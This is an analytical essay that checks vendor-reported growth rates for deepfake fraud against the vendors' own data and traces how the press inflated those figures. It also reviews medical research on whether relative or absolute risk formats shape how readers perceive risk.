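Learning that harmful conversations are now a smaller share of all conversations doesn't help a grieving family, so it is reasonable to object that rates are beside the point. Mengesha and colleagues agree that a trajectory doesn't show the scale of harm. A "mitigating" harm can be large and growing, and a "concentrating" harm that is already common may need attention before an "escalating" one that is still rare.

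Rates still help in working out what would reduce total harm. If harm grows because a chatbot's replies have become worse, its developer should fix the replies. If it grows because more people use the chatbot, better replies will reduce the total only if they lower the rate of harm faster than use grows, and limits on access may work better.

Exposure can also have benefits. Driverless cars had nearly twice as many crash reports in 2025 as in 2024, but if they replaced more dangerous human driving, the roads became safer overall. A count of driverless crashes can't show this. The argument doesn't apply to fraud, because nobody benefits from receiving more scam calls. If four times as many calls produce twice as many victims, fraud is doing more harm even though each call is less likely to succeed.

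Different decisions therefore need different figures.

| Decision | Figure needed |
|---|---|
| How many people to hire for a victims' helpline | Number of victims, and the work each case takes |
| Whether a new chatbot model is safer than the old one | Harm per comparable conversation |
| Whether to take a driverless taxi | Harm per mile, compared with the alternative |
| Whether a bank's scam filter works | Losses per attempted scam |
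| What to charge for AI insurance | Harm per use, cost per incident and amount of use |
| Whether to allow a wider rollout | Harm per use, multiplied by the expected use |

A regulator needs to look at both totals and rates. If driverless cars tripled their 2025 mileage to about 560 million miles and the rate stayed at 5.4 crash reports per million miles, the annual number of reports would rise from 1,021 to about 3,000. To keep the total at 1,021, the companies would have to cut the rate to 1.8.

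## How company threat reports produce growth figures and the press repeats them

Journalists and officials rely on security companies for figures on deepfake fraud, because these companies see attempts that hardly anyone reports to the police. The companies often publish growth rates without the counts behind them, but their reports usually contain enough other numbers for a reader to check the rates, and some of the best-known rates fail that check.

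### Signicat's 2,137%

Signicat wrote that deepfakes rose from 0.1% of the fraud attempts it detected to about 6.5% over the three years to early 2024, and that they were "up 2137%". A rise from 0.1% to 6.5% is a 65-fold increase, or growth of 6,400%, whereas growth of 2,137% is only about a 22-fold increase.

Both figures could be right if deepfakes' share of attempts rose 65-fold and their number rose 22-fold, but total attempts would then have fallen by about two thirds (22.4 / 65 = 0.34). Signicat reported that total attempts rose 80%. With that rise, a 65-fold increase in share would mean 65 × 1.8, or 117 times as many deepfake attempts.

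Rounding can't explain the gap. The 0.1% could be rounded from a figure as high as 0.15%, but even from 0.15% the share rose 43-fold. To get 2,137% from the shares alone, the baseline would have to be 0.29%, which rounds to 0.3%. Either the figures come from different products or groups of customers, or one of them is wrong. Signicat doesn't explain the mismatch. It sells fraud detection and would seem to benefit from a larger figure, but it publicised the smallest of the three possible growth rates.

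Signicat also published data from a single product, its video identity check. Injection attacks, in which the fraudster feeds a video straight into the software instead of holding something up to the camera, rose from 1.5% of that product's fraud cases in 2021 to 7.5% in 2024. The video may be a deepfake or an ordinary recording, so this fivefold rise isn't a measure of deepfakes. But the 1.5% baseline is 15 times as large as 0.1%, so a small error in it would change the growth rate much less.

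The next edition shows how a growth figure covering several years can hide a year with little growth. According to Biometric Update's *Businesses fight identity fraud surge with misplaced confidence, lack of insight*, Signicat's 2025 data show fraud attempts up 88% over four years and identity fraud attempts up 69%. The 2024 edition reported increases of 80% and 74%, respectively, over three years. If both periods start in the same year and the data are comparable, total fraud attempts rose only about 4% in the latest year, and identity fraud attempts fell about 3%.

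### A survey answer becomes a measurement

Signicat's other famous figure, that 42.5% of detected fraud attempts use AI, is the average guess of 1,206 fraud managers in an online survey from spring 2024. They weren't especially well placed to guess, since only 32% said they had heard of deepfake impersonation, and no AI technique on the list was more widely known. About three quarters agreed that deepfakes would never be convincing enough to fool financial institutions, though a similar proportion called them a common way to commit identity fraud.

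Signicat's *42.5% of fraud attempts are now AI-driven* (2024), an October press release, presents the guess as AI's actual share of detected fraud attempts. The following year Pindrop, an American company that screens calls to the customer-service lines of banks, insurers and retailers, repeated the figure as fact in its *Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025). The same report contains Pindrop's own count, in which machine-generated voices accounted for 0.90% of confirmed fraud. The two numbers don't contradict each other, because AI can help with fraud in many ways that don't involve a fake voice on the phone.

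### Pindrop's 1,300%

Pindrop reported that deepfake attacks grew by more than 1,300% in one year, from one every two days to seven a day. Those figures are consistent, since seven is 14 times 0.5. But in the press release for the report, Pindrop (2025) kept the 1,300% and the seven a day and changed the baseline to one a month. That would be an increase by a factor of about 213, or growth of roughly 21,000%.

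The "seven a day" figure may also describe only the busiest call centres, not the whole customer base. Pindrop's chief executive said on a Biometric Update podcast that the company was seeing one deepfake a day per customer, and seven a day at some customers.

Pindrop's data for 2024 support several other growth rates.

| Pindrop's measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
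| "Non-live" share of calls, first to last quarter of 2024 | 0.12% | 2.11% | 1,658% |
| Deepfake attacks, over one year | One every two days | Seven a day | 1,300% |
| "Non-live" share of calls, first quarter to full year 2024 | 0.12% | 0.94% | 683% |
| Machine-voice fraud attacks a day at large national banks, first to last quarter of 2024 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 244% |
| All fraud as a share of calls, 2023 to 2024 | 1 in 756 | 1 in 599 | 26% |

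Pindrop's *Deepfake fraud could surge*, a web summary of the report, gives a growth figure of 680%, but a later Pindrop publication cites the same report for a rise of 880%.

Pindrop counts a call as "non-live" when its software detects a synthetic voice or a recording. Recordings made up about two thirds of these calls in 2024. Pindrop acknowledges that a television in the background can trigger the detector, and that some callers use synthetic voices for good reasons, such as a disability. Pindrop also trained the software on 500 speech generators in 2024, up from 120 in 2023, so it could probably recognise more synthetic voices even if callers used no more of them.

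Confirmed fraud with a machine-generated voice was far rarer than non-live calls. About 1 call in 599 was fraudulent, and 0.90% of those used such a voice, or about 1 call in 67,000. The software flagged 1 call in 106 as non-live. If the two figures cover similar calls, about one flagged call in 630 was confirmed fraud. Some of the others were surely harmful too, because criminals use bots to test stolen account details in automated phone menus long before anyone confirms a fraud.

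By these numbers, deepfakes can explain only a small part of the general rise in phone fraud. Even if there had been no machine-voice fraud in 2023, the 2024 cases would account for only about 4% of that year's increase in Pindrop's overall fraud rate.

Pindrop forecast that deepfake-related fraud would grow 162% in 2025, from 0.8% to 2.1% of all fraud. The share was already 1.95% in the last quarter of 2024, so it had to rise only slightly for the forecast to come true.

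Pindrop's *The Year Trust Broke* (2026) reports that AI fraud rose 1,210% during 2025 and other fraud rose 195%, but gives no counts for either. A spokesperson told CFO Dive that the data came from more than 50 major US customers, and CFO Dive wrote that AI fraud "has now outpaced traditional fraud". AI fraud did grow faster in Pindrop's data, but there was almost certainly still less of it than traditional fraud.

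Suppose these customers started with 1,000 cases of fraud, nine of them with machine-generated voices, matching the 0.90% share for 2024. AI fraud would then have grown from 9 cases to 118, and other fraud from 991 to about 2,920. Other fraud would have grown by nearly 18 times as many cases as AI fraud. With the higher AI share at the end of 2024 as the starting point, it would still have grown by about eight times as many.

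### Onfido's 3,000% and its successors

The figure of a 3,000% rise in deepfakes, which Entrust repeated in 2024, came from Onfido, an identity-checking company that Entrust bought that year. Vincent Guillevic, who ran Onfido's fraud laboratory, wrote in *Protecting digital integrity in the age of deepfakes and identity fraud* that deepfakes had risen 3,000% in 12 months. A journalist could not have found a source closer to the data, but the article gives no baseline.

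The latest edition, Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud*, covers September 2025 to August 2026. It reports that deepfake detections rose 165%, to an average of one every three minutes, or about 175,000 a year. That implies about 66,000 the year before, or one every eight minutes. But two editions earlier, Entrust had reported one every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year.

Together, the figures imply that deepfakes fell by more than a third in the middle year, but Entrust reported a 58% rise in deepfaked selfies that year. Rounding is too small to explain the discrepancy. Entrust probably changed what it counts as a deepfake, or its mix of customers changed. Either change would make it unsafe to combine growth rates from different editions.

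According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GenAI and Deepfakes Drive Digital Forgeries and Biometric Fraud*, the middle edition drew on more than a billion identity checks. Its 66,000 deepfakes amount to fewer than one in 15,000 checks.

The latest edition may also indicate how much the number of checks grew. Entrust reports that the *volume* of injection attacks rose 224% and that their *rate* rose 40%. If both figures describe the same attacks, and the rate is per check, Entrust's software performed about 2.3 times as many checks as the year before. Deepfakes per check would then have risen about 15%, not 165%. This calculation is uncertain, because Entrust also gave 40% as the rise in injection attacks a year earlier, and the number may have been carried over. But it shows how much of the increase a vendor reports could come from the vendor performing more checks.

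### Shufti's 495%

The *Deepfake Fraud Index Report* from Shufti, which checks identities for crypto exchanges, banks and gambling sites, projects a 495% rise in deepfake fraud in 2026. The company scaled its January to May figures up to twelve months and compared the result with 2025, so a burst of attacks in the spring would count 2.4 times.

Shufti doesn't publish counts. It sets each 2025 figure to 100 and gives the 2026 projection on that scale, so a value of 173 means a rise of 73%. Multiplying each type's share of 2025 deepfake fraud by its growth shows how much that type contributes to the 495%. The table sets all deepfake fraud in 2025 to 100.

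| Type of deepfake | 2025 | 2026 (projected) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 11.9 | 475 | 3,892% |
| Synthetic identities | 42.3 | 73 | 73% |
| Face swaps | 17.6 | 21 | 21% |
| Live video | 28.1 | 26 (derived) | −9% (derived) |
| Total | 100 | 595 | 495% |

Documents account for about 94% of the projected rise. The other three types together grow by about 36%. Shufti left live video out of its 2026 projections, but subtracting the other types from the total suggests a slight fall in live video.

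Shufti's *Identity Fraud Report 2026*, which covers the first half of the year, supports this reading. Documents made up 80.1% of AI-enabled fraud, synthetic identities 12.3%, injected video 4.0% and face swaps 3.6%, all close to the shares implied by the table.

The 495% figure depends on what Shufti calls a deepfake document. The half-year report includes in this category genuine documents with a substituted photo or changed details, which criminals could make with ordinary editing software long before generative AI. If Shufti's analysts or software began to label more of these forgeries as deepfakes in 2026, part of the 40-fold rise comes from that relabeling. AI tools may well have made forged documents much more common, but outsiders can't tell how much more without counts and a stable definition.

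### Set beside official figures

Readers can learn little from vendors' growth rates about how much fraud involves AI. Figures for AI's share of fraud are more useful, but the available ones measure very different things.

| Source | Cases covered | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Signicat's survey, 2024 | Managers' estimates for detected fraud attempts | 42.5% |
| Signicat's detection data, 2024 | Fraud attempts that use deepfakes | 6.5% |
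| Pindrop, 2024 | Confirmed phone fraud with machine-generated voices | 0.90% |
| FBI, 2025 | Investment-fraud complaints that mention AI | About 6% |

The FBI's share is probably too low, since victims often can't tell what was fake. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI, with or without AI, rose 52% in 2025, and reported losses rose 32%. Pindrop cites the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, which put reported losses from all kinds of fraud at $12.5 billion in 2024, up 25%. These increases are serious but far smaller than the thousands of per cent in the vendors' headlines.

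AI fraud can rise quickly while fraud overall falls. *AI and Payments Fraud*, by the American bank BNY, cites both Pindrop's figure of 1,210% growth in AI fraud and a finding that identity fraud fell from 2.6% to 2.2% of checks worldwide. The figures come from different companies, but they are compatible if AI fraud started from a small enough base.

### How a baseline disappears

The press kept repeating Signicat's percentage for months. The report was already public when FinTech Global's *Signicat report reveals growing threat of AI-driven identity fraud* (2024) covered it on 31 May 2024. The press release that Treasury Today carried came almost nine months later and still referred to "the last three years". Quinn then called it "fresh research".

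The details changed as the figure travelled:

- BetaNews' *Deepfake fraud attempts grow over 2,000 percent* kept both shares in a quotation from a Signicat executive, who said that going from 0.1% to 6.5% "represents an increase of 2,137 percent". Anyone with a calculator could have spotted the problem. The article also attributed the data to the survey, though the shares came from Signicat's detection systems.
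- Quinn kept the later share, one in 15, but dropped the 0.1%. The article also reported that 71% of AI fraud attempts succeed. The managers' estimate was 29%, so someone seems to have read the wrong slice of a pie chart.
- CIR Magazine's *Financial firms face 2000% rise in deepfake scams* turned attempts into scams, and one company's data into a rise "across the financial and payment sectors".

Each change is small, and a busy journalist could make any of them without meaning to mislead. But nearly all of them make the threat look larger or the evidence broader, as Barr's speech on bank security did.

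The press repeated Pindrop's baseline, but in the wrong version. On the day of the press release, Cyber Daily's *Fake views* (2025) reported the rise from one a month to seven a day, and BenefitsPRO's *Insurance companies experienced an increase in AI-driven fraud attacks in 2024* (2025) did so eleven days later. VoxBooster's *Deepfake Statistics 2026*, an online collection of statistics, repeats it but cites Pindrop's full report, where the baseline is one every two days. The compiler presumably copied the number from the release or the news and then cited the report. All three baselines come from one press release, though a reader who sees the same number in several places may take the repetition for confirmation.

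The press treated Shufti's forecast similarly. Biometric Update's *Shufti forecasts 39X more deepfake ID documents attacks this year* explained that the projection for documents came from five months of data, but called the 495% rise "nearly five-fold" when it is nearly sixfold. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) wrote that 2026 was "on track" for the rise without mentioning that the projection used five months of data. It correctly gave the growth in synthetic identities as 73%, but Identity Week's *Deepfakes projected to spike 495% by end of 2026* misread the 173 on Shufti's scale as a 173% rise.

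News coverage can also inflate the status of a source. In February 2026, a Guardian headline called Atherton's roundup of new entries in the AI Incident Database a "study", which suggests that somebody had estimated how common deepfake fraud was. The roundup was a blog post that listed and grouped three months of additions, and it didn't make such an estimate.

Headlines can give different impressions of the same data even when every number is correct. Some headlines about the IWF's 2025 data led with the 14% rise in all AI imagery, and others with the rise of over 26,000% in videos. The Irish Examiner's headline had no percentage but referred to "thousands more" videos, which gave readers a better idea of the scale than either percentage.

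### What vendors gain and what they know

A growth figure in a vendor's report is partly an advertisement, because a steep rise makes customers more likely to buy. Signicat's report ends with several pages on the company's products, and Shufti matches each type of deepfake with the product that catches it.

The incentive seems to affect which numbers the companies promote more than which numbers they publish. Pindrop printed the 0.90% and the warning about background televisions in the same report as the 1,300%. Shufti said its projection was an estimate, not a confirmed result. Readers who open the original report can often use the company's own data to correct the headline, as the calculations above do.

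Entrust opened its latest summary by reporting that fake documents fell to 2.5% of those it checked, the lowest rate in the report's eight years. It then argued that the fakes had become more sophisticated, with 39% now of medium quality, compared with about 2% a year earlier. The increase could reflect better forgers or stricter grading. Entrust sells fraud detection, so it has a reason to look for bad news behind a falling rate, but its claim may still be correct.

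Pindrop's forecasts are some evidence that it isn't simply exaggerating, because a company that only wanted to frighten customers would be more likely to forecast too high. Pindrop predicted that phone fraud would rise 4% in 2024 and then measured a 26% rise. It forecast a 162% rise in deepfake fraud for 2025 and later reported 1,210%, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

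Changes in who the customers are can also bias the figures. A bank that has just lost money to a cloned voice has a strong reason to buy a detector. Once it does, its attacks enter the vendor's data, so the vendor's count can rise even if criminals make no more attempts than before. Dividing the count by the number of calls or checks corrects for having more customers, but not for having customers who attract more attacks. Following the same customers from year to year would help with both. Pindrop did this for four financial institutions, where non-live calls rose by an average of 354% in 2024, about a quarter of the headline figure.

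Companies have understandable reasons to keep their counts private, since a total could reveal to competitors how much business they have. A rate such as Pindrop's "1 in every 599 calls" shows a bank how common phone fraud is without revealing how many calls Pindrop screens. The company could publish its deepfake fraud figures in the same form.

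## What medical research found about relative and absolute figures

People may well react differently to a threat when it is presented as "up 1,300%" than when it is presented as "1 in every 599 calls". Medical researchers have studied this kind of difference since at least the early 1990s, mostly with figures about drugs. In medicine, an absolute risk is the share of people who suffer an event in a given period, such as 30 in 100,000 women a year. A relative figure, such as "twice the risk" or "a 50% reduction", compares two absolute risks.

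### The 1995 pill warning

In October 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contained the hormones desogestrel or gestodene, carried twice the risk of venous thromboembolism (a blood clot in a vein) as older pills. The regulator estimated that there were about 15 cases a year per 100,000 women on an older type of pill and about 30 per 100,000 on the newer ones, according to Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament. The relative increase of about 100% was therefore an absolute increase of about 15 cases a year per 100,000 women.

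Officials posted 190,000 letters on 18 October and planned a public announcement for the following afternoon, by which time they expected most doctors to know. Broadcasters began asking about the story at 9 a.m. on the 19th, so officials made the announcement at noon. Four days later the government's Chief Medical Officer defended the warning in The Independent, in an article titled *Anatomy of a Pill scare* (Calman, 1995). He wrote of "twice the risk" without giving an absolute number, but he explained that the risks of all these pills were small and the risks of pregnancy far higher, and he advised women to finish their current course and see a doctor.

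Many women stopped taking the pill. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, in *Risk Communication*, report 26,000 additional conceptions (a 3.3% rise) and 13,600 additional abortions (a rise of almost 9%) in the following year. They put the cost of the abortions to the National Health Service at about £46 million. Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health Information and Health Outcomes*, compared the change around October 1995 with the change around the previous October. They estimate that the warning raised conceptions by about 7%, abortions by 9% and births by 6–7%, mostly among women who were under 25 or poorer.

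The two accounts agree on the number of additional abortions but not on the number of additional conceptions. About half of the additional conceptions ended in abortion according to the first account, but only a fifth to a quarter according to the second. It's hard to say how many of these pregnancies were unwanted, though the number was clearly in the thousands.

The expected benefit was much smaller. According to Hansard (1995), the government estimated that following the advice would prevent about two deaths and 100 to 150 clots a year. That estimate fits the published risks if between 670,000 and a million women were taking the newer pills.

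Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer also point out that pregnancy raises the risk of a clot to 12 in 20,000, twice the risk on the newer pills. At that rate, 26,000 additional pregnancies would cause about 16 clots. The warning could therefore have prevented more clots than it caused, and its main harm was the unwanted pregnancies.

Researchers disagree about whether the warning prevented any clots. *Effect of 1995 pill scare on rates of venous thromboembolism* (Farmer, Williams and colleagues, 2000) found practically the same clot rate among pill users after the warning as before it (ratio 1.04, 95% interval 0.78 to 1.39). Del Bono and colleagues take this as disproof of the doubled risk, but other researchers don't. *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths*, a French study, states that research since 1995 has shown a higher risk with the newer pills. *A Tale as Old as Time* reports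 that by the end of 1998, three major studies without industry sponsorship had found the higher risk and three sponsored ones had not. On balance, the warning seems to have had a real basis.

The absolute figures may have been less accurate than the relative one. The 1995 estimates were equivalent to 1.5 and 3 cases per 10,000 women a year. Pulse, a publication for British family doctors, later reported a European review that put the risk at 5 to 12 cases per 10,000, depending on the product. The review's higher figure is still roughly double its lower one, but each is more than three times the corresponding 1995 estimate. The comparison is rough because the review covered more products.

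Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer believe that many unwanted pregnancies and abortions might have been avoided if women had known the absolute numbers. That's plausible, but the episode can't prove it, because no comparison group received the same warning with absolute numbers. Some women would probably have stopped taking the pill after any official warning about it. It would take an experiment to separate the effect of how the risk was expressed from the effect of the warning itself.

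### Larger and more persuasive

Researchers have run many such experiments. In 2011 Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 35 studies with 83 comparisons. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* explains the formats with a drug that cuts the risk of a hip fracture over three years from 10% to 5%:

- The relative risk reduction is 50%.
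- The absolute risk reduction is 5 percentage points.
- The number needed to treat is 20, because 20 people must take the drug for one additional person to avoid a fracture.

The studies measured reactions on different scales, so the reviewers converted the results to a common unit, the standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average score with one format − average score with the other) / standard deviation

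The standard deviation describes how much individual answers vary. An SMD of 0 means the two formats have the same average score, and an SMD of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart. If scores follow a bell curve, an SMD of 0.66 means a typical reader of the first format scores higher than about 75% of those who read the second.

In the table, a positive number means a higher score for the format named first. The brackets hold 95% intervals.

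| Outcome | Relative v absolute reduction | Relative reduction v number needed to treat | Absolute reduction v number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) |
| Perceived size of the benefit | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) |
| Persuasiveness | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

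People judged the same benefit to be larger and found it more persuasive when it was presented as a relative reduction rather than an absolute one. The evidence for persuasiveness is stronger, because the confidence interval for perceived size almost reaches zero. Cochrane found no overall difference between how health professionals and consumers responded.

For understanding, the SMD was 0.02, but the interval includes a moderate advantage for either format, so the result doesn't show that people understand both equally well. It rests on only three studies, as Understanding Uncertainty's *"Official": it does matter how risk statistics are presented* points out. A later review of 91 studies, *Evidence-based risk communication* (2014), concluded that people answered more accurately when given absolute reductions than relative ones. Most of those studies were small and they varied widely, so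 absolute figures probably help understanding, but by an uncertain amount.

None of the studies in Cochrane's review involved policymakers, and none measured what people went on to do. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer mention research in which health authorities rated rehabilitation and screening programmes much more favourably when they were shown the benefits as relative reductions. Cochrane may have classed such people as health professionals, and their ratings don't show which programmes they would fund.

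The most recent large review, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), covers 101 studies of patients and the public. It grades each conclusion by the credibility and consistency of the findings. It rates the evidence as strong that relative differences make a treatment seem more effective than absolute differences do, and as moderate to strong that they have more influence on what people intend to do. Adding an anecdote also strengthens intentions. The review found too little evidence to draw any conclusion about trust in the information.

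"Strong" here means that Benda and colleagues are confident the effect exists, not that it is large. The grade for perceived effectiveness rests on two findings, one of high and one of moderate credibility, and concerns how effective a treatment seems to readers rather than whether they judge it correctly.

### Who is overreacting?

If people are more impressed by "a third fewer deaths" than by "4% instead of 6%", they may be too impressed by the first figure or not impressed enough by the second. Both figures are correct, so the difference in reactions doesn't show which is the case.

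Perneger and Agoritsas dealt with this problem by giving some people all the figures. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) describes their experiment, a postal survey of more than 1,400 doctors and 1,121 recent hospital patients in Geneva. Everyone read about the same imaginary trial of a new drug, with the results presented in one of four randomly chosen forms.

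| Form of the result | Doctors who rated the new drug more effective | Patients who did |
|---|---|---|
| Survival: 96% against 94% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Deaths: 4% against 6% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Deaths reduced by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three | 69.8% | 71.2% |

The people who saw everything responded much like those who saw only the two death rates. The relative figure made people too favourable, with odds of a positive rating more than four times those of the group that saw everything. Survival rates are also absolute figures, but they made people too unfavourable. So absolute figures can also mislead, depending on which outcome the writer counts.

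The researchers had expected doctors to be harder to sway than patients, but the differences between the two groups were small enough to be due to chance.

An earlier experiment suggests why relative figures are so persuasive. In 1993, Malenka and colleagues asked 470 patients to choose between two equally effective drugs for a serious disease, one described by its relative benefit and the other by its absolute benefit. About 57% chose the drug with the relative figure and 15% chose the other. Further questions suggested that the patients ignored the baseline risk and treated the disease outcome as certain, in which case a 50% reduction would save half of all patients. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 28% of people could identify the absolute benefit even when they were given the baseline risk and the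 relative reduction.

### Adding the baseline may not be enough

Stating the baseline next to a relative reduction did not lower doctors' average rating of a drug in a study by Marcatto, Rolison and Ferrante (2013), *Communicating clinical trial outcomes*. They asked 95 hospital doctors in Italy to rate the effectiveness of an invented drug for high blood pressure from −3 to 3. The drug was described as cutting deaths over five years from 7.8% to 6.3%, or by about a fifth. The average rating was 1.22 with the absolute figures, 2.07 with the relative reduction alone, and 2.24 with the relative reduction and the 7.8% baseline.

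Including the baseline did not lower the rating. Each group had only about 30 doctors, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the average rating rose. Readers may not multiply the relative figure by the baseline. The doctors in the absolute group didn't have to, because they saw both death rates.

Dentists had trouble even when they were given the rates both with and without treatment. Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*, described an imaginary gum disease to 101 dentists in Rio de Janeiro. Without treatment, 4 in 100 patients would lose several teeth. With treatment 3 would, and with treatment plus antibiotics 2 would. Half of the dentists read these numbers, and the other half read that the baseline was 4% and that the treatments reduced the risk by 25% and 50%. The researchers then asked how many patients in 100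 each treatment would keep from losing several teeth. The correct answers were 1 for treatment alone and 2 for treatment plus antibiotics.

Only 31% of the dentists given absolute numbers got both answers right, compared with 25% of those given relative reductions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Absolute numbers helped more clearly on the second answer, which 50% of the absolute group and 29% of the relative group got right. They also led to fewer gross errors. In the absolute group, 45% thought that at least 20 patients in 100 would benefit, compared with 69% in the relative group.

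Many dentists in the relative group wrongly answered 25 and 50, applying the percentages to all patients instead of to the 4 in 100 at risk. In the absolute group, common wrong answers were 97 and 98. These dentists counted every patient who kept their teeth as helped by the treatment, although 96 would have kept them without it. Dentists who made either mistake failed to account for the baseline, which they had just read.

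Contrary to most other research, the dentists given absolute numbers rated the treatment as *more* effective than the other dentists did. Their average rating was 6.1 out of 10 against 4.5 without antibiotics, and 7.0 against 6.3 with them. The dentists who believed that 97 patients in 100 would benefit may have raised the average. Absolute figures don't reliably lower people's estimate of an effect, particularly when people misunderstand what the figures represent.

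### The BBC experiment

Most of these studies used imaginary drugs, but Farmer, Freeman and their colleagues worked with the BBC on a real news story, which ran on the BBC News website in March 2019. They published the results in November 2026. The story reported that people who ate more mushrooms were less likely to have mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory and thinking. One version described the difference as a 50% reduction. The other gave the rates as roughly 9 in 100 among people who ate more than two portions a week and 19 in 100 among those who ate less than one.

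The website chose a version at random for each reader whose browser allowed it and showed everyone else the absolute version. A link at the end of the story led to a survey, and the analysis includes 1,093 people. Some had to recall the figures they had read, and others had to convert them. This meant that 189 readers of the "50%" version had to estimate the two absolute risks, which the story hadn't given them.

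| | Higher risk (few mushrooms) | Lower risk (more mushrooms) |
|---|---|---|
| True figure, per 100 | 19 | 9 |
| Median guess after the relative version | 17 | 9 |
| Mean guess after the relative version | 23.6 | 12.7 |
| Median error after the relative version | 11 | 6 |
| Median error after the absolute version | 0 | 0 |

The median guesses were close to the true numbers, which the readers hadn't seen, but 97% of the readers were wrong. Some guessed far too high and others far too low, so the errors largely cancelled out. Farmer and colleagues call this a "wisdom of the crowd" effect. It doesn't much help a person deciding alone, because individual guesses were typically 11 points away from a true risk of 19.

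Counting wrong answers is a strict measure, since it seems to include near misses such as 20 and 10, so the size of the errors is more informative. The readers with a median error of 0 unsurprisingly did better, because they only had to repeat what they had just read, while the others had to guess. The experiment's contribution is to show how widely the guesses varied when the story left the numbers out.

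Thirty of the 189 gave a higher risk for people who ate more mushrooms, the opposite of what they had read. Among the rest, the most common answer put the second risk at half the first. Many readers therefore understood the 50% reduction but didn't know the baseline risk it applied to. More educated readers were no better at guessing the baseline.

In this experiment, absolute numbers made no difference to how interesting people found the story (p = 0.97), which may reassure editors who worry that such numbers are dull. The two versions also didn't differ overall in how easy people found them to understand. Readers of the relative version rated it harder to understand if they first had to estimate the absolute risks, probably because the question, which ordinary headline readers don't get, made them notice what they didn't know.

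The survey participants weren't typical of the public. They chose to click on the link, their average age was 52, and about 80% had a degree. Farmer and colleagues also stress that the survey used one story about a reduction in one health risk. They say they can't know how well the findings apply to other subjects, rising risks or baselines of a different size, and AI misuse differs from the story in all three ways.

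### Do the findings apply to AI harms?

The best argument that these findings apply to AI harms is that readers who see only a percentage have to guess the baseline. Most have much less to base that guess on for deepfakes than for memory loss, which many have seen in a relative. Even among the fraud managers in Signicat's survey, only about a third had heard of deepfake impersonation.

Farmer and colleagues doubt that the crowd's median guess would stay accurate for a rare or obscure risk, such as one with a baseline of 1 in 10,000, or for a subject that many people misunderstand in the same way. People tend to overestimate small risks. Entrust's figures imply that its software found a deepfake in fewer than 1 in 15,000 checks, and someone who has read a year of alarming headlines would probably guess a much higher rate.

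Doctors in Geneva reacted to the formats almost exactly as patients did, even though they work with medical results, so professional experience may not protect people from the effect of format. Bank regulators and security managers may do better with fraud figures, but that would need evidence.

Other parts of the medical research apply less well here. Malenka's patients and the dentists in Rio seem to have read a percentage reduction as a percentage of all patients. That mistake is possible with 50% but not with 2,137%, because no bank can have 2,137% of its customers defrauded. If enormous increases mislead people, they must do so in some other way, perhaps through their size alone. The SMDs of 0.41 and 0.66 come from risk reductions, which can't exceed 100%. A figure like 26,385% could have a much stronger effect, or readers could dismiss it as meaningless.

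The IWF's count of 3,443 AI videos also differs from an absolute medical risk, such as 30 in 100,000, because it has no denominator. A woman can see her own chance of a clot from the medical figure, whereas the video count is comparable to the "100 to 150 cases a year" in the pill story. Trials that compare "a third fewer deaths" with "4% instead of 6%" therefore can't show what happens when a writer replaces a growth rate with a count that has no denominator.

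A count may sound more alarming than the percentage. Farmer and colleagues give the example of unemployment, where a rise of 18,000 people can sound worse than a rise of 0.1%. Investment-fraud complaints to the FBI rose 52% in 2025, or by about 25,000, and it isn't obvious which figure would worry people more. But for a rise from 2 incidents to 12, "ten more incidents" almost certainly sounds milder than "up 500%". Switching from percentages to counts could therefore make small problems seem smaller and large ones larger, though this is a prediction rather than a finding. Such an effect would usually help people set priorities.

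Patients in the experiments judged a treatment they might take themselves, whereas a minister or a bank manager has to compare several harms to other people, some frequent and mild, others rare and devastating. The Geneva study used the group with all the figures as the standard for judging the other groups. An equivalent group for AI misuse would also need to know how severe each harm is and how many cases go unrecorded, which nobody knows well.

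The medical experiments also presented their numbers as facts, but every count of AI harms depends on who was looking and how hard they looked. Benda and colleagues found no studies on how showing uncertainty affects people's reactions to a difference between two risks. An exact count from a poor source might give readers more confidence than it deserves. The pill figures are a reason for caution, since later estimates of the absolute risks were several times higher.

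*Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?*, whose subject is closer to AI misuse, tested whether people reason better about an internet security problem with frequencies, such as 2 in 100, than with percentages. For medical tests, Cochrane had found that people understood frequencies clearly better (standardized mean difference 0.69). In the security problem, about a quarter of participants answered the easier question correctly and about 15% answered the harder one correctly, with either format. The harder question was vaguely worded, and the experiment didn't compare relative with absolute changes, so it is weak evidence that the medical finding doesn't apply to computer security. Still, it is a reason not to assume that medical results will hold there.

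No known trial has tested whether stating the growth of AI harms in relative or absolute terms changes how people rank those harms, what companies spend on fraud detection, or how governments respond. The medical trials make it likely that a growth rate on its own gives many readers a poor idea of scale, but they can't show how large the error is for AI misuse or whether it changes anyone's priorities.

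Absolute figures aren't always the better choice, even in medicine and public safety. Farmer and colleagues accept that a relative figure may suit a small risk when the consequences are severe and the precaution is easy, such as wearing a seatbelt. Phoning a director back before sending money is a similar precaution against voice-cloning scams. The call takes a minute, so it can be worth making even if such scams are still rare.

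## When fast growth from a small base is a real warning

Counts can mislead as badly as percentages. Someone ranking problems by size at the end of 2024 would have put the IWF's 13 AI videos near the bottom, but a year later there were 3,443. When a harm keeps multiplying, its future size depends far more on its growth rate than on the number of cases so far.

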